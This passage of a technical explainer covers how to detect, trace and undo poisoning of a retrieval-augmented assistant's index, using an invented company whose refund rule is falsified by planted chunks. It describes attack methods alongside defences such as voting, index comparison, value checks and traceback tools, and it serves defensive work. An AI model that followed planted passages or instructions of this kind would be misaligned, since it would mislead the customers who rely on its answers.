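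A simplified vote shows when this guarantees the right answer. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten chunks for a question about the refund period. Without an attack, seven lead the model to answer "14 days" and three don't address the question. Now someone plants chunks that give the period as "40 days", and in the worst case each one replaces a chunk that supports the right answer.

| Planted chunks | Votes for 14 days | Votes for 40 days | Result |
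|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 14 days |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 days |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 14 days |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 days |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 40 days |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 40 days |

If $m$ chunks support the right answer before the attack and the attacker plants $t$, the right answer keeps at least $m - t$ votes and the false one gets at most $t$. The right answer is therefore certain to win if

$$m - t > t, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad t < \frac{m}{2}$$

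With seven chunks supporting the correct answer, the vote returns that answer despite three planted chunks, regardless of their content or fluency. This is guaranteed if the model answers correctly from each supporting chunk and no clean chunk supports the false answer.

Voting cannot recover information that isn't in the context. PoisonedRAG often fills all of the top five results, and the separate answers would then be unanimous but wrong. Xiang and colleagues say that, in general, the problem is solvable only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones. They mainly tested one malicious passage among ten.

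Under those conditions, with no attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly on RealtimeQA, a benchmark about recent news, compared with 69% for an ordinary pipeline. The researchers could prove that for at least 38% of the questions, no single planted passage would make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of the attacks they ran from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, were small or are now old.

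A model that answers from each passage separately can't combine facts from two passages, which some questions require. Putting passages in larger groups helps, but one planted passage can then spoil an answer that also rests on several clean ones. The method also needs many more calls to the language model. In the TRIS comparison, which retrieved 50 passages, RobustRAG made 31 to 36 calls per question.

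*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the original text. The model again answers from each passage separately, but an NLI model then checks which answers contradict each other. The system selects the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict and gives the whole set to the language model at once. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. In the paper's example, two of five passages are malicious, passages 1, 2 and 3 form one consistent set, and passages 1, 2 and 5 form another. The system uses the first set because passage 3 ranks above passage 5.

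If the NLI model made no mistakes, this method would keep every clean passage and reject every malicious one whenever the attacker controlled fewer than half. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for a model that makes some errors. If those errors are rare enough and at most a fifth of the passages are malicious, the chance of selecting a malicious passage falls rapidly as more passages are retrieved. This result is of little use for a system that retrieves only ten passages, so the experiments matter more there.

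In one experiment, the attacker replaced one of ten passages with instructions to give a false answer. These are the shares of correct answers with GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions:

| Method | No attack | Attack on the top passage | Attack on the tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pipeline | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

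Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance, while RobustRAG lost six percentage points. A filter that keeps the largest consistent group of passages helps the attacker once the planted passages form that group. In GuardRAG's comparison, attacks succeeded against ReliabilityRAG 14 to 20% of the time with three planted passages and 37 to 46% with five. With five, it did worse than no defence on two of the three benchmarks.

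The vote protects the invented company least when few chunks support the right answer. If only one wiki page states the refund rule, one chunk supports the right answer, and a single planted ticket can tie the vote or push the page out of the retrieved results. Chunk overlap may put the rule into two chunks, but one planted chunk can still displace one of them and leave a tie. The company needs at least three supporting chunks to be sure of withstanding one planted chunk.

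A customer can also get several votes by opening several tickets, which the company could prevent by counting all customer tickets as one source. One version of ReliabilityRAG samples passages according to a reliability weight, so the company could give its official policy pages more weight than tickets. The weights would also help after a legitimate change to the refund period, when one updated page has to outweigh dozens of old tickets that quote the previous rule, but they wouldn't protect against someone who can edit the policy page.

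## How can a team notice, trace and undo a bad update?

The invented company releases a new index every Sunday, in which 5,000 of the assistant's 200,000 chunks are new or changed. The team can check the index before customers use it, watch it afterwards, and remove bad text when someone reports a wrong answer. Experiments support some of these steps, while others are engineering judgement, based on how the system works and not on tests.

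| Stage | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Record the origin of every vector | Small laboratory test, for removal only |
| Before release | Compare search results from the old and new index | Engineering judgement |
| Before release | Check stated numbers against approved values | Laboratory test on simulated edits to tax documents |
| Before release | Scan for personal data and search as different users | Engineering judgement |
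| After release | Watch sources, ratings, memories and machine-written text | Engineering judgement |
| After a bad answer | Trace the answer to a passage | Laboratory tests with planted texts |
| After a bad answer | Hide text by source, batch or item | Small laboratory test |
| After a bad answer | Keep hidden text out of restored and rebuilt indexes | Engineering judgement |

### A record for every vector

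A team can't remove every vector that came from a compromised account unless it knows which ones they are. Xu and colleagues, who proposed the deadline for unchecked text, store a lineage record with each vector. The record lists the document, its source and version, the ingestion batch, the embedding model's version, the chunk's parent and the vector's identifier.

The company should also record a hash of the text and the account that last edited it. The team can then remove one customer's tickets without removing every customer's, which it couldn't do if the source were recorded only as "support tickets".

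Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter these records. The company would have to keep them in a separate database, with different credentials from those used to write to the index.

### Comparing the old and new index

The team runs a fixed set of 500 test questions against last week's index and the new one. For each question, it calculates the share of the top k chunks that both indexes return:

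$$O_k(q) = \frac{|\mathcal{R}_{\text{old}}(q) \cap \mathcal{R}_{\text{new}}(q)|}{k}$$

If four of the five chunks are the same, the overlap is 80%. A clean release also lowers the overlap. New and changed chunks make up 2.5% of the index, so if they appear in the results as often as other chunks, they will fill about 63 of the 2,500 places. Two HNSW graphs of the same data can also give slightly different results, because the algorithm assigns nodes to layers at random. An exact search avoids this and takes little enough compute to be practical for 500 questions.

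The average overlap is a poor way to detect a targeted attack, because one planted chunk in the results for one question lowers it by only 0.04 percentage points. Reading the 63 or so chunks that entered the results is more useful and takes about an hour at one minute each.

The comparison has to cover each chunk's text as well as its identifier. If someone changes "14 days" to "40 days" on the refund page, the same chunk may still rank first, and comparing only identifiers would give an overlap of 100%. Comparing hashes of the text makes the edited chunk count as new.

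A new embedding model changes the normal level of overlap. For many questions, two good models may retrieve only three of the same top five chunks, so 60% overlap could be normal after a model change but alarming in an ordinary week. The team can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of changes to the corpus by first embedding last week's corpus with the new model.

| Comparison | What changed | What a difference reflects |
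|---|---|---|
| Last week's index and last week's corpus under the new model | The model | How the new model ranks the same text |
| Last week's corpus under the new model and the new index | The text | The week's new and edited chunks |

The second comparison has the same baseline as an ordinary week. The extra embedding run would cost the company at most about $21 at the prices given earlier. The first comparison still matters because the effects of a tampered embedding model would appear there.

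The team should also count how many test questions return each chunk:

$$N_k(c) = \sum_{q} \mathbf{1}[c \in \mathcal{R}(q)]$$

The average chunk appears for only 0.0125 of the 500 questions, so a new chunk that appears for 25 of them is worth checking. It may be a general returns policy that belongs in those results.

Counting how often each chunk appears in the results can miss a black-hole attack whose vectors are spread over many topics. Suppose an attacker plants 2,000 vectors, 1% of the index, and they take half of the 2,500 places in the results, which is within the range that Li and colleagues measured. Each vector then appears less than once on average, so the team should also add up the counts by batch and source.

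### What 500 test questions can miss

Suppose planted text affects one in 1,000 of the questions that customers ask. The chance that 500 random test questions include at least one affected question is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

The team would need about 3,000 random questions to reach 95%. It can do much better with 500 if it divides them by topic. Suppose 1% of customers' questions are about refunds and all the affected questions fall within that 1%. One refund question in ten is then affected. A random set of 500 contains about five refund questions, but a set with 20 questions on each of 25 topics contains 20:

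$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

The experiments with visibility deadlines support this approach, because the planted passages were retrieved for some other questions on the targeted topic but for no unrelated ones. Even at the lowest rate measured, 12%, a set of 20 questions on the topic would have a 92% chance of retrieving a planted passage at least once. However, those experiments used simple passages, and a more precisely targeted one might affect only a single question.

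Sampling by recently changed source helps in the same way. Suppose the company has just begun to crawl a supplier's website, which provides 100 of the week's 5,000 items, and five of those 100 are planted. A random check of 500 items from the whole week has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Reading all 100 items from the new site includes all five and takes a fifth of the work.

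The team can also start from the changed text. For each new chunk, a language model writes a question the chunk could answer, and the software checks whether the chunk appears in the top five results and what the other four contain. This takes 5,000 searches and finds chunks that compete with the official refund page, even if nobody had thought to ask about refunds. It would probably miss a passage that is retrieved only when a query contains a secret trigger phrase.

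Each of these probabilities is the chance that the team is shown a planted chunk, not the chance that it catches the attack, because a reviewer may still accept a believable refund rule.

### Checking numbers against approved values

The edit from 14 to 40 days barely changes a passage's embedding. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compared 174 pairs of government-style passages that differed in one number. The average cosine similarity within a pair was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left a similarity of 0.9998.

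Patil also derives a bound. If the changed number occupies $t$ of the $n$ tokens in a passage $d$, and $B$ is the largest change in any one token's vector, then

$$\lVert \phi(d') - \phi(d) \rVert \leq \frac{t}{n}\,B$$

The proof assumes that only the number's own tokens get new vectors. In most current embedding models, each token's vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

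RAGShield extracts each amount from a passage, along with what it refers to, and compares it with the amount other sources give for the same item. If three sources give the deduction as $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, it flags the new document. A second check flags values that change at a time of year when the agency doesn't usually change them.

To test the method, Patil took 2,742 passages from publications of the US tax agency, the IRS, and generated 430 false versions of dollar amounts in them. RAGShield caught all 430, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%. The score was perfect largely because the test altered only amounts that the extractor had already found in at least two passages. When Patil tried seven ways of evading the extractor, such as spelling out the numbers, it caught 69% of the attempts.

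The test for false alarms was weak because the 100 Wikipedia passages it used contained no amounts of the relevant kind for RAGShield to flag. False alarms are most likely with official documents, which can state different correct amounts for different years or groups of people.

The company could adapt the idea by keeping a short list of its important rules, each with an approved value and an owner. A chunk that gives a refund period other than 14 days would then wait for review, unless the owner had approved the change. Old tickets that quote last year's period would cause false alarms, so the check would work best on wiki pages and new text.

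### Why a valid signature isn't enough

Some systems accept a document only if a trusted account has signed it cryptographically. Patil shows that this does nothing against an insider with valid credentials. If $A$ is such an insider and ASR is the attack success rate, then

$$\text{ASR}(A, \text{signature check}) = \text{ASR}(A, \text{no defence})$$

The proof is a short constructed example, not an experiment. The insider changes a number and signs the new version, which then passes any check that verifies only the signature. An outsider with a stolen account can do the same.

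The company's tickets have a related weakness, because a ticket can correctly name the customer who sent it and still contain a false refund rule. Signatures still keep out documents from unknown senders, and they identify the account whose other edits the team should inspect. The company could also require a second employee to approve each change to the few pages that set refund and payment rules, which would stop one dishonest editor but not two working together.

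### Personal data and different users

Before release, the team scans the 5,000 new and changed chunks for personal data. Pattern matching works well for card numbers and email addresses, which have a regular form, but it will miss a customer's description of an illness in a refund request. A language model may recognize such a description, and an employee should also read a sample from each source.

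The team then searches the new index through test accounts for two customers, a support agent, an ordinary employee and a manager. Each restricted source contains a harmless test document with a unique phrase, so the team can check the filter without exposing real salaries or other private data. If a customer's search returns the phrase from the salary folder, the filter has failed.

If the assistant has a shared cache, the team should ask about a restricted page from the manager's account first, then ask the same question from the employee's account. If the team starts with the employee's account, the cache is still empty and the leak won't appear.

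### Watching the live index

After release, the software can compare each source's share of the retrieved chunks with its share of the index. If a supplier's site accounts for 0.5% of the index but 10% of the retrieved chunks, the difference needs an explanation, which could be a new product launch. Five chunks from the same customer account in a single answer are more suspicious than five from different parts of the wiki.

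For ratings, the team needs to know how many votes to expect. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers a week on each of 200 topics, and users vote on 0.1% of them, the rate of "love" reactions in Meta's data. Each topic then gets one vote a week on average. If votes arrive independently, the chance of six or more on a given topic is

$$1 - e^{-1}\sum_{j=0}^{5}\frac{1}{j!} \approx 0.06\%$$

An alarm at six votes would go off by chance about once every eight weeks across all the topics. Real votes come in clusters, for instance after a delivery failure, so false alarms would be more frequent. The threshold would catch someone who casts 20 votes in a week, but not someone who casts two a week for ten weeks.

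For shared memories, a team should track how many people other than the author receive each entry. If a new entry soon appears in many other people's answers, as the planted message did in the InjecMEM test, the team should hold it back until a reviewer has checked it.

If the share of the context written by the assistant rises steadily, the assistant is retrieving more of its own answers. This share doesn't count answers copied into the wiki without a label.

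### From a bad answer to a passage

On Wednesday a customer complains that the assistant promised 40 days for a refund. To find the cause, the team needs to know which chunks the model received when it gave that answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore logs the question, the identifiers of the retrieved chunks, the full prompt, the position of each chunk in it, and the answer. Without such a log, the team could only search today's index, which may no longer return the same chunks. The logs will contain customers' personal details, so they need access limits and an expiry date.

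RAGForensics, presented in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), automates the search for the poisoned chunks behind a reported wrong answer. It retrieves the top k chunks for the question and uses a language model to check whether each one pushes towards that answer. It sets aside the chunks that do and retrieves again until it has k chunks that don't.

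In tests on three question-answering benchmarks, with 50 wrong answers per attack and GPT-4o mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It can also check whether retrieved text caused the error at all, by removing the flagged chunks and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the fault probably lies in the model. The method doesn't cover attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one.

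RAGForensics also did badly against attacks that make the model refuse to answer. It missed 54 to 87% of the planted texts in such attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, according to *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers. The paper attributes the misses to instructions in the planted texts that mislead the judging model.

The replacement, RAGOrigin, first sets how many of the top-ranked chunks to examine. It gives the language model the first five chunks, then the next five, and so on, and checks whether each group produces the wrong answer. It stops once half of the groups tested don't produce it. For example, if the first two groups produce the wrong answer and the next two don't, it examines those 20 chunks. This can find planted texts that just missed the top five and would have moved up after a cleanup.

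RAGOrigin then scores each chunk $u$ on three things, and puts them on a common scale before averaging them:

$$\text{RS}(u) = \frac{\overline{\text{ES}}(u) + \overline{\text{SC}}(u) + \overline{\text{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the chunk and the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question given the chunk, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then clusters the chunks into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and reports the high-scoring group as poisoned.

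On the same two benchmarks, RAGOrigin classified 97 to 100% of the texts correctly across nine attacks, including those that cause refusals. After the researchers removed the texts it identified as poisoned, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing one answer took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on eight high-end GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the judging model.

Clustering into two groups always produces a high-scoring group, even when nobody planted anything, so the company should use the remove-and-ask-again check before it trusts the result. Both systems also depend on users reporting errors honestly. The judge in RAGForensics is instructed to ignore whether the answer is true, so RAGForensics could flag the official refund page if a customer falsely reported "14 days" as wrong. An employee has to confirm the error before the software hides anything.

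Because this method doesn't depend on whether a document is true or why it was written, it is useful when the error was an accident. An outdated wiki page pushes the system towards a wrong answer just as a planted ticket does, and the team needs to find it in either case.

### Tracing words and phrases

Two methods from 2026 look inside the passages. TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, works before the model answers, so it doesn't need a complaint. It measures how strongly each token in the retrieved chunks affects the probability that the model begins with "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $y$ is that opening, the influence is

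$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \rVert_2$$

TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several chunks, then checks them in a second pass. Its best detection rates were above 90% for nearly all models, and its lowest false-alarm rates were under 10%, but these came from different settings. At a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of the poisoned retrievals and flagged 13% of the clean ones.

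The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of results in which several clean passages agreed on the right answer. Searches of the company's index return many such sets, because dozens of tickets quote the same refund rule. TRACE would also be less effective against a single planted passage, since the false answer wouldn't recur. It also needs the model's gradients, which a company can compute for an open model but can't get from a commercial service.

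Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, needs only the logged prompt and ordinary access to the model. It hides one chunk of the prompt at a time and runs the model again. It then picks the chunk whose absence most weakens the wrong answer and repeats the test on that chunk's sentences, then on phrases, and finally halves the phrase until it has a short span. In the refund case, it might end at the words "40 days".

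This precision would let the team correct one false sentence on a long policy page and keep the rest available. Cui and Liu compared methods across two benchmarks, five kinds of attack and six models. They report that RAGCharacter best balanced finding the planted words with not selecting too much other text.

| Method | Starts from | Access it needs | Time or work per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | A reported wrong answer | Search and a judging model | 5–17 seconds in the TRACE researchers' re-implementation |
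| RAGOrigin | A reported wrong answer | Search, the answering model, a judging model and a small open model | 1.3–2.2 seconds on eight GPUs |
| TRACE | The retrieved chunks, before an answer | The model's gradients | 1–9 seconds |
| RAGCharacter | A logged answer | The full log and repeated model calls | Up to 23 replays per round plus the halving steps, for at most three rounds |

The times come from different machines, though the TRACE paper ran both TRACE and RAGForensics on the same models. Any of these times is manageable for a few complaints a week. Only TRACE has to run on every question, so users would notice an extra second or more, and a 13% false-alarm rate would mean 130 false alarms per 1,000 clean answers.

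### Hiding the bad text

The trace leads to a ticket that a customer opened on Friday. The team should hide it at once, but it must also decide what else to hide. Xu and colleagues compared three scopes in a small laboratory test:

| What the team hides | Poison removed | Clean content lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the source | 100% | about 83% |
| Everything in the ingestion batch | 100% | about 43% |
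| The identified items only | 100% | 0% |

The paper doesn't specify what total the clean-content percentages are based on. If they are the clean share of everything removed, hiding a source removed about five clean items for each poisoned one. The zero in the last row depends on the researchers knowing exactly which items were poisoned, whereas a company that has traced one ticket may have missed four others.

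Xu and colleagues recommend the narrowest scope the evidence supports. If one customer's account wrote several false tickets, the team should hide everything from that account. If someone stole the credentials of the ingestion program, every item in the batch is suspect, and if the team hides them all, the company loses the use of up to 5,000 new and changed chunks. It can reduce this loss by showing the previous versions of edited pages, if it kept them.

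Restoring last Sunday's entire index is simpler but works only if the bad text arrived after that Sunday. It also brings back every error that someone has corrected since then. Before deciding, the team can check the lineage record to see when the ticket entered.

Hiding a large source can leave some questions with too few chunks, because some systems search first and drop the hidden items afterwards. If the assistant needs five chunks and fetches ten candidates, it has too few whenever more than five of them are hidden. In a test where 30% of all items were hidden, searches that fetched twice as many candidates as needed returned too few results 0.7% of the time when the hidden items were scattered at random, and 8% of the time when they were clustered by meaning, as one supplier's pages would be. Fetching four times as many as needed removed the problem in that test.

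The team should then repeat the customer's question to check that the ticket no longer appears. In one configuration, where the vector database filtered out hidden items, 29 to 48% of searches made immediately after the change still returned them. None did when a separate database filtered the results.

The false rule may also have spread into cached answers, stored conversations and other tickets. If the log links each answer to the chunks used to generate it, the team can delete every cached answer that used the hidden ticket. The team can also use the log to find the customers who were promised 40 days, so the company can write to them.

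### Keeping it out after a restore

Suppose the database fails on Thursday and the team restores Sunday's backup. The backup contains the ticket as a visible entry, so the assistant starts promising 40 days again. Re-embedding the corpus from a stored copy of the text also brings the ticket back, as does the next update if the ticket is still open in the support system.

Xu and colleagues therefore call for deletion records that outlast the deletion. The system has to keep each record as long as any copy of the removed item exists, and apply that record during every restore and rebuild. They didn't test restores or rebuilds, so the details are a matter of judgement.

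A deletion record that contains only the vector's identifier can fail, because a rebuild may assign new identifiers. A hash of the chunk will no longer match if the team changes the chunk size. The record should therefore also include the original ticket and its version, and the ingestion program should check these records before it embeds anything. The record of a customer's erased address must not contain the address itself; the ticket number is enough.

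The company can test this without waiting for a failure. The team restores an old backup to a separate machine, applies the deletion records, and asks the system how long customers have to request a refund. If the answer is 40 days, the restored index isn't ready for customers.
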